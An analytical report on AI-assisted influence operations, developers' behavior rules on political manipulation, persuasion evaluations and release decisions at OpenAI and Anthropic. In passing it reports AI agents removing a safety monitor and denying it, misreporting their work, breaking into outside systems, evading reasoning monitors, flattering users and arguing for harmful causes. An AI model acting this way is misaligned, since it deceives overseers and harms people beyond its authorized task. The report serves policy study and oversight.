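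"Dark Clark" is the most worrying example of this, because its operators mainly used ChatGPT for paperwork. OpenAI saw them write reports to an unknown superior and discuss wages, hiring and firing, but in most cases it did not see them use its models to create campaign content. OpenAI's most successful known adversary therefore exposed itself largely through office work that it could have done without AI, or with a model on its own computer. If the operators had done that, the fake emails, the research center and the press stories could all have gone ahead, and OpenAI might have seen very little of them.

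Operators are also becoming more careful. Anthropic found them rotating accounts, removing metadata, and reaching Claude through intermediaries that hide their location. Some kept lists of words that their AI agents had to avoid. Because of these habits, a fall in detected operations would be weaker evidence that there were fewer operations.

The successful campaigns also lasted a long time. The earliest known article in "Bogus Bylines" appeared in July 2025 and the latest in October 2026, the month OpenAI announced the bans. The operators therefore placed articles for about fifteen months, though they may not have used ChatGPT throughout.

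### Outsiders, returning operators and the share missed

Outsiders saw parts of "Dark Clark" well before OpenAI published anything about it, but OpenAI showed who was responsible. In March 2026 Lupa Media reported on a TikTok video that falsely accused Ecuador's government of recruiting citizens to fight for Ukraine. OpenAI later tied the video to the operation. Fact-checkers could show that such a claim was false, but they could not read the operators' reports to their superiors. Huo (2026) points out in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that those reports shed light on campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

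In the Central African case, the lead itself came from All Eyes on Wagner, an outside project that investigates Russian influence networks. On 7 July 2026 it published a report on Politology's use of ChatGPT and Claude, based partly on subscription invoices. Lautman notes that the investigators did not establish whether the ChatGPT subscriptions had any connection to "Dark Clark". Anthropic's own systems had evidently not led it to a user who was producing material for a national radio audience every day, although he was giving Claude explicit political instructions.

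Banned operators may soon return. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) has a chapter on "recidivist" activity by STORM-2035, an Iranian operation that OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. OpenAI (2025) also found that a Russian operation promoting a brand called Newstop Africa was consistent with activity the company had reported the year before.

Some operators move to a different company's model. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* links the people behind "A2Z", which OpenAI had disrupted in 2024, to an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed. OpenAI could make the connection only because Anthropic had published enough detail. When an operator switches to an open-weight model, there is no second company to publish such detail.

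These returns show that investigators sometimes recognize the same people again, even on another company's service, but also that losing an account had not stopped those people. The cases cannot show how many others came back unrecognized.

There appears to be no public estimate of the share of operations that developers miss. In principle, it could be estimated the way biologists count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and then check what share of the next catch is marked. Suppose a developer has caught 30 operations. Outside investigators, working separately, then find 20 that used the same developer's model, including 12 the developer had already caught. The developer therefore caught 60% of the outsiders' sample. If that rate holds generally, there were about 50 operations in total, and the developer missed about 20.

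Real investigations don't fit the method well. It assumes that the two searches are independent, but the lists overlap more than independent searches would because outsiders and developers exchange tips and both find careless operators more easily. The extra overlap makes the developer's record look better than it is. Outsiders can also rarely tell which model produced a text, unless they obtain something like the Politology invoices.

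A developer could avoid part of this problem by searching its logs for texts published by influence operations that outsiders had exposed without its help. It could then report how many of the responsible accounts it had already banned. The result would still leave out operations that nobody had found, but it would measure how often the developer misses operations that others find.

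## Do models follow the rules on manipulation in their behavior specifications?

An operator whom investigators never notice still has to get usable text out of a model, and developers try to make that harder with behavior specifications. The amount of protection depends on what the specifications forbid and how reliably models follow them.

### What OpenAI's rules forbid

In its Model Spec, OpenAI makes a broad promise about manipulation but gives its models a much narrower rule. Under one of the "red-line principles" in the 27 October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) commits not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. This promise covers every deployment, including products that other companies build on OpenAI's models, but it appears in an overview, before the instructions addressed to the model.

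The narrower rule, "Don't facilitate the targeted manipulation of political views", is one of those instructions. It prohibits models from giving advice or producing content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups. One of OpenAI's examples is a campaign ad that plays on young Americans' fears about the Chinese Communist Party. The rule has "root" authority, the highest level in the Spec, so even OpenAI's system messages cannot override it.

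OpenAI also tells models not to steer users toward the models' own agendas, whether by using psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or leaving out certain viewpoints. The company says it intends to optimize responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on site that doesn't benefit them.

Companies that build on a model can still make it take sides. In one of the Spec's examples, a company instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the model should say no and argue against it. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. It relies on its usage policies, which forbid some kinds of deception, to deal with companies that abuse this freedom.

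### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Under the Spec, the model should write a persuasive speech on why Candidate X is the best choice in an upcoming election, because the speech is for a broad audience. But it should refuse to write social media posts that stir up anti-government feeling among 18-to-25-year-olds in Great Britain by stressing their economic worries. It can instead offer posts about personal finance and the British economy for a general audience.

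In a harder example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters is thinking of voting for Candidate X and asks the model to change his mind. A flat refusal would be unhelpful, since he wants to hear the other side. OpenAI wants the model to give him general arguments for the other candidate and information on subjects he cares about, but no persuasion tailored to him. The model can't check who is typing, so without this limit, OpenAI explains, anyone could get around the rule "by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate".

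Mowshowitz complained in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that many of the Spec's examples are too easy to show where the line should be. The example of the father is an exception, but the criticism fits one in which a user asks for a letter that plays on a neighbor's "insecurities" to turn him against the mayor. Few real users would state this intention so plainly. A campaign is more likely to ask for a letter to shopkeepers about parking charges, and OpenAI's examples don't settle whether such a letter exploits the shopkeepers or just informs them.

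OpenAI's rule prohibits tailoring, but tailoring may not be what makes models persuasive. In Hackenburg's UK experiments, prompting a model to argue with facts and evidence mattered more than personalization, although Salvi's debates suggest that personalization does matter. A model that followed the rule perfectly could still produce much of the material that changed people's minds in the UK study. The better argument for the rule is that it hinders campaigns from privately telling each group something different.

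The Spec also allows things that the usage policy forbids. Someone who delivers the speech for Candidate X at a campaign rally has probably broken OpenAI's ban on political campaigning, even though the model did what OpenAI intended.

### How the wording changed

The rule was already in the edition of 12 February 2025, two months before OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2025) explained that it was being cautious because its models' "persuasion capabilities" were advancing. It kept that explanation in the October edition, along with a remark that it was exploring ways to let models engage with more political content. OpenAI did not specify in either edition how persuasive a model would have to be for the rule to become stricter.

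In February the ban on political manipulation had "platform" authority, the same level as OpenAI's system messages. Mowshowitz called platform-level instructions "essentially a full backdoor", because whoever controlled them could override everything else. By October OpenAI had split the level in two and placed system messages below root rules. OpenAI would now have to change the Spec, or the detailed policies that belong to it, to lift the ban. Some of those policies are not public.

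OpenAI also reworded the exception for ordinary political content. The February edition allowed "general persuasive political content", including content for or against a particular politician, party or campaign. The October edition based the exception on the audience instead, covering political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whatever its subject. This probably changed little in practice.

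The refusals in the examples changed more. In February, the model was supposed to answer the request about the neighbor with a one-sentence apology. In October, it was supposed to explain that it can't write messages that exploit a specific person's insecurities, and then offer a persuasive letter that isn't personally targeted. Users learn from this explanation where the line is, and dishonest users can use it to rephrase the request.

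According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the five values in the 29 October 2026 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI made its new guidance on supporting human agency a default, which is weaker than a root rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the edition with the previous one and found the red-line principles unchanged and the order of authority fundamentally the same, so the promise about targeted or scaled manipulation still stands.

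Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and not by exploiting psychological weaknesses or biases. This applies to any subject, but only to Claude's own attempts to persuade people. If a user asks for a persuasive essay to show to others, Claude has to judge the possible harm instead. Outsiders can test a fixed rule more easily than they can test good character, though good character may help in situations no rule anticipated.

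### From a written rule to a reply

OpenAI trains its models to follow the Spec, using different techniques for different kinds of behavior. One technique, deliberative alignment, teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Once the model is in use, OpenAI can add system messages, such as ones that apply different rules to younger users. Companies and users then add their own instructions.

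Models don't always follow their behavior specifications. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, for the October 2026 edition, OpenAI said again that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec and that it was testing new training methods. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

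OpenAI gives several reasons for the gap. Training may lag behind a revision of the Spec, or may accidentally teach behavior that conflicts with it, as happened when GPT-4o began to flatter its users. Training also can't cover every situation that comes up in real use. Finally, a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, which may matter most for manipulation. For example, a model that has learned to refuse political requests that mention an age group would turn down the posts for 18-to-25-year-olds, but might write the same posts for "people in their first job".

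### How closely models follow the rules

In March 2026 OpenAI published Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. OpenAI found broad improvement from older models to newer ones. It acknowledged that part of the improvement came from judging older models by more recent policies, but considered that effect small. A few scenarios per statement can reveal that a model has misunderstood a rule, but they provide little evidence of how often a determined user could get around it.

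*SpecEval* (2025), an audit by outside researchers, tested 16 models from six developers against published behavior specifications, using other models to write the test prompts and judge the answers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average, but lower on avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI's models did better on presenting varied political opinions and on avoiding judgmental refusals. One might expect this pattern from models trained to help with nearly all political requests, since they will sometimes help with the forbidden ones too.

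Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest average in the audit, at 84%. The audit measured it against Anthropic's constitution, and a developer could raise its model's score by writing rules that are easier to follow, so the result doesn't show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is less manipulative than GPT-4.1. Both models were released in the first half of 2025, and their developers have since replaced them several times.

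### Willingness to persuade people toward harm

A model that refuses to help a terrorist directly may still agree to talk someone else into terrorism. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval to test for this. Researchers instruct the tested model to persuade a user of a statement, ranging from "cake is better than pie" to an argument for joining a terrorist group. A second model plays the user for three rounds of conversation, and a third judges whether each of the persuader's messages was an attempt to persuade.

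The test counts attempts, whether or not they succeed. FAR.AI, which developed it, argues in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* that earlier work overlooked whether models were willing to try. Counting attempts also avoids an ethical problem, since researchers can't try to radicalize real people to see whether it works.

In August 2025, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and two Gemini models argued for conspiracy theories and controversial positions nearly every time. On plainly harmful topics, such as mass murder, torture and human trafficking, even the most cautious model tried to persuade the user in about a quarter of cases. The same models almost always refused direct requests for help with such crimes.

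FAR.AI repeated the test in February 2026 with newer models. The table gives the share of conversations on plainly harmful topics in which each model tried to persuade, according to *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*.

| Model and setting | Attempts on plainly harmful topics |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Near zero |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% |
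| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning | About 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | About 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, shorter prompt | 75% |

Gemini's high score did not depend on the two sentences that the shorter prompt left out, one presenting the conversation as research and the other telling the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. Scores for successive versions of Gemini Pro rose and fell with no overall trend, and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash refused more often than Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that training can bring such attempts close to zero, so Google's result probably reflects a lack of attention to this behavior.

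Google DeepMind had itself reported the increase in willingness, but saw no evidence that Gemini 3 Pro had become better at manipulation. FAR.AI replies that the average odds of changing people's beliefs roughly doubled between the two Gemini generations in Google DeepMind's own tests, but that the tests had too few participants to establish a difference. It thinks the newer model is most likely also more effective. The wide margins of error make that a guess, but they also make the lack of a detectable difference less reassuring.

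GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15–20% of requests on conspiracy theories and on undermining human control of AI, though earlier models almost never refused. Many of GPT-5.1's responses to these requests may comply with OpenAI's rules. Under the October 2025 Spec, models should argue for any point on the spectrum of opinion when asked, and follow companies' instructions without "trying to police the truth". Someone who uses the output to mislead people may break the usage policy. A model that follows the Spec more closely wouldn't necessarily refuse more of these requests.

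Further training can undo some of a model's restraint. In *Emergent Persuasion*, researchers fine-tuned a model only on examples of persuasion about harmless topics. The model then became more likely to argue for controversial and harmful positions without being asked to persuade. Adjusting the model's internal activity toward a persuasive personality did not reliably have this effect. A company that trained a model to sell insurance could therefore weaken the model's refusals without meaning to.

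Open-weight models seem at least as likely as the older commercial ones to try to persuade users of conspiracy theories. Begmuratov's five-week course project, *reproducing farais study on llms*, tested four open-weight models on 100 statements promoting conspiracy theories, and they tried to persuade the user 85–100% of the time. Safety training also worked less well for small models in Uzbek, a language with little training text. The project was small, but this weakness matters because influence operations often work in several languages.

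All the commercial models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. Even a compliance rate near zero on current models would leave some risk, because people can keep trying. If a model complied with 5% of differently worded requests, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 20 wordings would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. One success is enough for a recruitment pamphlet, which the user can copy indefinitely. Refusals should be a bigger obstacle to running a chatbot that has to persuade thousands of people in separate conversations, because the model would need to comply repeatedly.

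### One conversation at a time

Even a model that followed every rule would have to judge most requests without knowing their purpose. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation or how the text will be used. For this reason, OpenAI considers spam and scams difficult to prevent through the model's behavior and addresses them mainly through other parts of its system.

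Suppose a campaigner wants the posts for young British adults that the Spec forbids. She asks what people in that age group worry about. In a new conversation, she asks for a short post about rising rents for a general audience, and in a third, she asks for ten variations in a more casual tone. She then pays a social network to show the posts only to 18-to-25-year-olds. The Spec would allow each request on its own, and the targeting happens on the social network. The model also has instructions to assume good intentions when a request is unclear, and never to ask about someone's intent in order to decide whether to refuse.

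People can also split up a dangerous biology project, but detailed instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whoever asks for them, so a model can learn to withhold them in any context. By contrast, a post about rents becomes part of an influence operation only when hundreds of fake accounts repeat it. The operation would violate OpenAI's promise about "scaled" manipulation, even though none of the model's replies broke the rule on targeting.

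The "Data Center Bandwagon" operation fits this pattern. ChatGPT wrote the operators' comments about electricity bills but refused to insult a Chinese dissident, probably because only the second request looked harmful by itself.

A longer memory would help somewhat. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's October 2026 Spec added guidance on using past conversations and memories to understand what people want. A model with access to the campaigner's earlier chats might connect her question about young people's worries with the posts about rents, but it couldn't connect them if she used separate accounts. Customers who reach the model through OpenAI's API also choose which earlier messages it receives, and can include replies it never wrote. OpenAI's monitoring systems are better placed to find the connection because they can compare requests across conversations and accounts.

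## Can a usage policy or a behavior specification hold back a release?

A usage policy cannot hold back a model's release, because it binds only customers, who can't use the model until it is released. The reviews OpenAI once required for customers' applications could delay those applications, but the models they used were already on sale. A behavior specification could hold back a release, since a developer can test a model against it and withhold the model if it fails. OpenAI had an opportunity to do this in April 2025, ten days after it moved persuasion out of its framework.

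### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The 11 April edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already contained the instruction "Don't be sycophantic". In one example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku that has the wrong number of syllables, and a reply that praises the poem without mentioning the syllables breaks the rule. The rule had only "user" authority, so a user could override it with an explicit instruction, but with the April update, users got flattery without asking for it.

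The cause was in training. At one stage, reward signals score the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals reflect accuracy or adherence to the Model Spec, and others reflect what users like. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. One of its model designers also blamed a system message with unintended effects, according to Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI*.

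Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests and safety tests on the update, had expert testers talk with it, and tried it with a small number of users. The safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and false statements, mainly to track progress. It had no launch test for flattery. The automated results were generally good and the trial users seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the favorable results and launched the update.

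By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see a problem with GPT‑4o. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* is more critical of OpenAI. It reports that an internal team had warned about flattery in a planned update, and cites a New York Times report that users' return rate had become a decisive measure of success. If the warning concerned this update, it seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged the problem, though the warning may have come from a different team than the testers.

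A capability threshold probably wouldn't have stopped the update either. The Preparedness Framework covers an incremental update only if it brings an unexpectedly large increase in capability, and a tendency to flatter is not an increase in capability. Even the old persuasion tests measured how well a model argued, not how readily it agreed. But the episode does show that a behavior rule can fail to hold back a release when nobody has made compliance a condition of launching. OpenAI had the rule and some signs of trouble, but gave more weight to the trial results and released the update.

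### The promise and the new tests

On 2 May 2025, OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to approve model behavior explicitly for each launch. It said it would treat deception, false statements, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was testers' impressions or indirect measurements, and even when trial users liked the model. This promise went further than a measurable trigger because it covered evidence that OpenAI could not reduce to a score. But outsiders can't easily tell when such a promise requires a company to block a release.

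OpenAI planned to add flattery to its pre-launch tests. Nearly six months later, it added two more subjects to its standard safety tests for future models, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). These were non-suicidal mental health emergencies, such as psychosis, and emotional reliance, which OpenAI describes as possible signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations.

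A person who relies emotionally on a chatbot may be easier to persuade. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. That share of the 500 million users it had reported in April would be 750,000 people.

The first results showed how many poor answers a launch without such a test could miss. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the version of GPT-5 that ChatGPT used by default in August 2025 gave acceptable answers to about 51% of the emotional reliance prompts, and that the October update raised this to about 98%. OpenAI had chosen difficult prompts, so the August model did much better in ordinary use. Still, people had been using it for weeks before OpenAI published a score.

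OpenAI didn't announce a score that a model must reach to be released. A precise one would be hard to set, since the clinicians who judged replies in these three areas agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. OpenAI also doesn't seem to have fixed which areas it reports on. Its later *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on mental health and on deceiving users, but the chapters on model safety and health have no heading for emotional reliance. OpenAI may have included emotional reliance among the challenging prompts it tested.

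### The launch that OpenAI called off

OpenAI eventually held back a model because of how it behaved. On 28 September 2026, it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model could complete harder tasks without help than its predecessor could, but was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more prone to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model wasn't reliable enough to release.

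OpenAI had promised to treat problems of this kind as blocking a release. In early 2025 it had used its deception tests mainly to track progress, but this time deception helped stop a launch. The decision is therefore good evidence that a developer can hold back a model for breaking rules of behavior, even if the model is more capable than any it sells.

The case is weaker evidence that the behavior specification alone held back the release. GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and at that level OpenAI must also protect against a model that takes harmful actions on its own. OpenAI had counted GPT-6 Astra's tendency to stay within its authorized tasks among those protections. A successor that strayed from its tasks more often might have failed the safeguards review under the Preparedness Framework, whatever the Model Spec said. It's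 unclear whether OpenAI based its decision on the framework, the 2025 promise or a more general judgment.

The circumstances also made it easier to hold back the release. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of the month and two other GPT-6 models the week before. It could therefore skip a model without leaving customers with an old one. OpenAI was also under pressure. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that, a week earlier, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorization. OpenAI published the system card for the next version, GPT-6.2, on 17 November.

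No developer is known to have held back a launch over flattery, emotional reliance or manipulation. An agent that misreports its work or uses a forbidden tool leaves a record that testers can check. Manipulation rarely leaves such a record, and people who try a manipulative model may rate it highly, as they did with GPT-4o.

### Have thresholds delayed anything?

Capability thresholds don't have a long record of delaying model releases. OpenAI's old Low and Medium levels had no operational role, and until April 2025 the company relied on its models' limitations for confidence that they were safe to deploy.

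The High threshold has changed releases, but it is not known to have delayed any. OpenAI described its preparations for a model with High capability in biology in June 2025, a month before it released ChatGPT agent with the required safeguards. In February 2026 it released its first model with a High rating in cybersecurity, also with safeguards. A developer that starts early enough can have the safeguards ready by launch, which is how the framework is supposed to work. The absence of a delay is therefore weak evidence that a threshold had no effect.

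The Critical threshold was one of two causes of GPT-6 Astra's delay. The other was that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face break-in | Pauses some training of its newest models for two weeks to secure its research systems |
| 7 August | Announces that it cannot rule out Critical capability in Astra, and pauses work on the model that falls short of stricter security controls |
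| 18 August | Keeps its largest planned training run on hold, along with a significant number of other tasks |
| 28 August | Restarts a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | Announces that Astra meets the Critical threshold and that its safeguards are sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Releases GPT-6 Astra |

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI wrote that it had delayed parts of both development and release. But the two-week pause was a response to the break-in, and OpenAI gave both the break-in and the threshold as reasons for slowing down, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay was due to the threshold. The extra controls of 7 August did follow directly from the threshold.

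Most of the delay came before OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and the release followed only two days after that conclusion. Acting early is a strength of the framework, which requires extra safeguards even when OpenAI only forecasts that a model will reach Critical. If OpenAI had waited for certainty, it would have continued training Astra under the old controls for most of August.

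It is less certain that OpenAI did everything the framework required. If a model is Critical in cybersecurity, version 2 requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it had not done so when Astra came close. It paused only the activities that fell short of its new controls. On a strict reading, it should have stopped all development of Astra until it had a Critical standard. OpenAI could answer that it had not yet found the model to be Critical in August, and that it had worked out the safeguards by September. The text allows that answer, so a pause depends heavily on when a company declares that a threshold has been reached.

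The threshold also changed what OpenAI released. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced security work to a small group of testers. It extended its monitoring of unauthorized actions to all outside use of Astra with tools, although it had estimated that such monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the internal work it covered. It also required the model to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use it, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). This requirement made a test of behavior a condition of use because the model was near a capability threshold.

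OpenAI released Astra despite a weakness in one of those safeguards. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the monitors that read its reasoning, it sometimes succeeded, and it was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in that reasoning. OpenAI judged the risk acceptable because Astra was otherwise less likely to break safety restrictions. The finding of Critical capability led to more safeguards and some delay, but it didn't require OpenAI to wait until every safeguard had improved.

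### Restraint that no threshold required

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to selected organizations that would use the model for defense. Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had no capability threshold for cyberattacks, and Anthropic stated in the model's system card that the policy had not required the decision.

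OpenAI, which did have such a threshold, made Astra broadly available and restricted only its most advanced cyber functions. The two cases differ in models, safeguards and timing, so they can't establish which company was more careful. They do show that a stricter written rule need not lead to a stricter release decision.

Anthropic's decision to limit access to Mythos Preview is the best precedent for managing persuasion without a threshold. A company that found a new model alarmingly persuasive could do the same. But Anthropic first had to notice the danger, and it had been testing its models' hacking abilities regularly. A company with no duty to test persuasion might not get that warning. Outsiders also couldn't rely on the company to keep limiting access, since it could lift a voluntary limit when, for example, a competitor released a similar model.

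### When a rival has weaker safeguards

If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, the Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI lower its own requirements in that area, subject to the conditions described earlier. OpenAI reasons that such a release raises the risk to the world regardless of what OpenAI does, which limits how much its own safeguards can achieve.

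Suppose that OpenAI would normally release a model rated High in biology only if it refused 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts. A competitor then releases an equally capable model that refuses 40%. OpenAI might conclude that, because a terrorist could use the competitor's model, lowering its own requirement to 50% would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to share information showing that it was still more protective than the competitor, but it could then release a model it would previously have held back.

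The clause requires OpenAI to keep stronger safeguards than the competitor, so if the competitor improved, OpenAI would have to improve too. But if the least careful developer had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet this requirement with very little, and only its own judgment about overall risk would prevent that. As standards fall, OpenAI could more easily judge that a release adds little risk, because each additional weakly safeguarded model adds less to what criminals can already do. If the competitor had published its model's weights, the effect could be permanent, since nobody can recall the copies.

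OpenAI did not invoke the clause on rivals in its August and September posts about Astra, but it can take competitors into account without it. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient for any release, it considers, among other factors, the existing risk from other companies' models and the safeguards on them. The framework requires OpenAI to publicly acknowledge an adjustment under the clause, but not this routine comparison.

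## What do outsiders get to see?

Outsiders can challenge a company's decision to release a model only if they can see the evidence behind it. OpenAI publishes much of that evidence for its Tracked Categories in system cards. For political manipulation, the public depends mostly on threat reports, although regulators may receive more by law. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card from September 2026 and its threat report from that June show how much the two kinds of document differ.

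### Tracked Categories in the Astra card

OpenAI provides a table of the biology tests it gave Astra, with the scores and indicative thresholds. The adjusted scores count refusals as correct answers.

| Test for the High level in biology | Score | Adjusted score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Correcting published lab protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
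| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Correcting unpublished lab protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

OpenAI treated Astra as High because three of the four adjusted scores were above their thresholds. A reader can see that one of those three is above its threshold only because of the adjustment, and where the thresholds came from. The 36.4% threshold, for example, is the 80th-percentile score among 12 scientists with PhDs. Astra scored below the threshold on all four current tests for the Critical level. OpenAI admits that three of those thresholds were difficult to set, and that it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

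OpenAI also discloses faults in its tests. It retired one biology test partly because some earlier versions of the model had worked out the number of correct answers from a label in the test software. It warns that Astra's perfect score on one hacking test may be inflated because the model's training data may have included the same software flaws.

The most striking evidence for the Critical rating in cybersecurity came from OpenAI's own experts, who supervised Astra but gave it no hints. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of a widely used browser that lacked some protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two sets of results don't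 quite agree, and OpenAI based its rating on the more worrying set, which was its own.

Other outsiders tested the safeguards and the model's conduct. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones. Four private companies looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's severity criteria. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, put Astra in simulated hacking exercises. When its instructions didn't mention whether it could use the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs.

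Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had only three days to test Astra. It cautioned that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra's output so often mentioned that it might be in a test. Caveats like this help readers judge how far to trust a result. But OpenAI controlled the testers' access, so their work was not fully independent.

Readers learn less about the decision to release Astra. OpenAI published a summary of its internal Safeguards Report and said that its leadership had found the safeguards sufficient after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. It withheld the full report, which includes details that attackers could use.

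Outsiders also had almost four weeks' warning from OpenAI's August announcement about Critical cyber capability, which the company made to be transparent with the public and security researchers.

Because the cards cover the same categories each time, readers can follow changes between models. In September, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra below the High level in AI self-improvement. By 17 November it had rated GPT-6.2 Astra High, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Four days after GPT-6.2 Astra's release, Mowshowitz published a section-by-section review of the new card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

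### Persuasion in the same card

The Astra card doesn't appear to include any test of how well the model persuades or manipulates people. Its closest tests cover emotional reliance and deception.

To test emotional reliance, OpenAI had simulated users hold long conversations with Astra and try to get it to break the rules. OpenAI scored the share of replies that complied with its safety policies, and Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The deception tests mostly measure how honest the model is about its own work, such as whether it claims to have checked something it hasn't. On coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol made false claims roughly four times as often as Astra.

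Neither result shows whether Astra is better than its predecessor at changing a voter's mind. Readers who want to know how persuasive OpenAI's models are have to look at system cards from early 2025 or at experiments by academics, who usually get a model only after its release. By contrast, Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a chapter on manipulation.

### What a threat report adds

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes two Chinese influence operations. The report's stated purpose is to help other companies, governments, civil society and the public "better identify and disrupt" such campaigns. Details of individual cases serve that purpose better than averages would.

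For instance, OpenAI compared the operation on tariffs with earlier Chinese campaigns against rare-earths companies, which the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security firm Mandiant had identified. Social networks can follow up by searching for related accounts, and researchers can compare the tactics with those in the earlier campaigns.

Outsiders can check some details without special access. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* quotes an example from OpenAI's August report on the Burke Institute. The institute's website carried an article on the China-Pakistan Economic Corridor under the name of a University of Nottingham professor. OpenAI believes the text came from a Cambridge University Press publication by someone else. Anyone who can get the Cambridge publication can compare the two.

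Numbers are much scarcer. In both the June and August reports, OpenAI wrote that it had banned "a cluster" of accounts, without saying how many. It chose which cases to describe and gave no total for the period or estimate of the share it had missed. It also doesn't publish on a fixed schedule, so if several months pass without a report, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI found nothing, was still investigating or decided not to publish.

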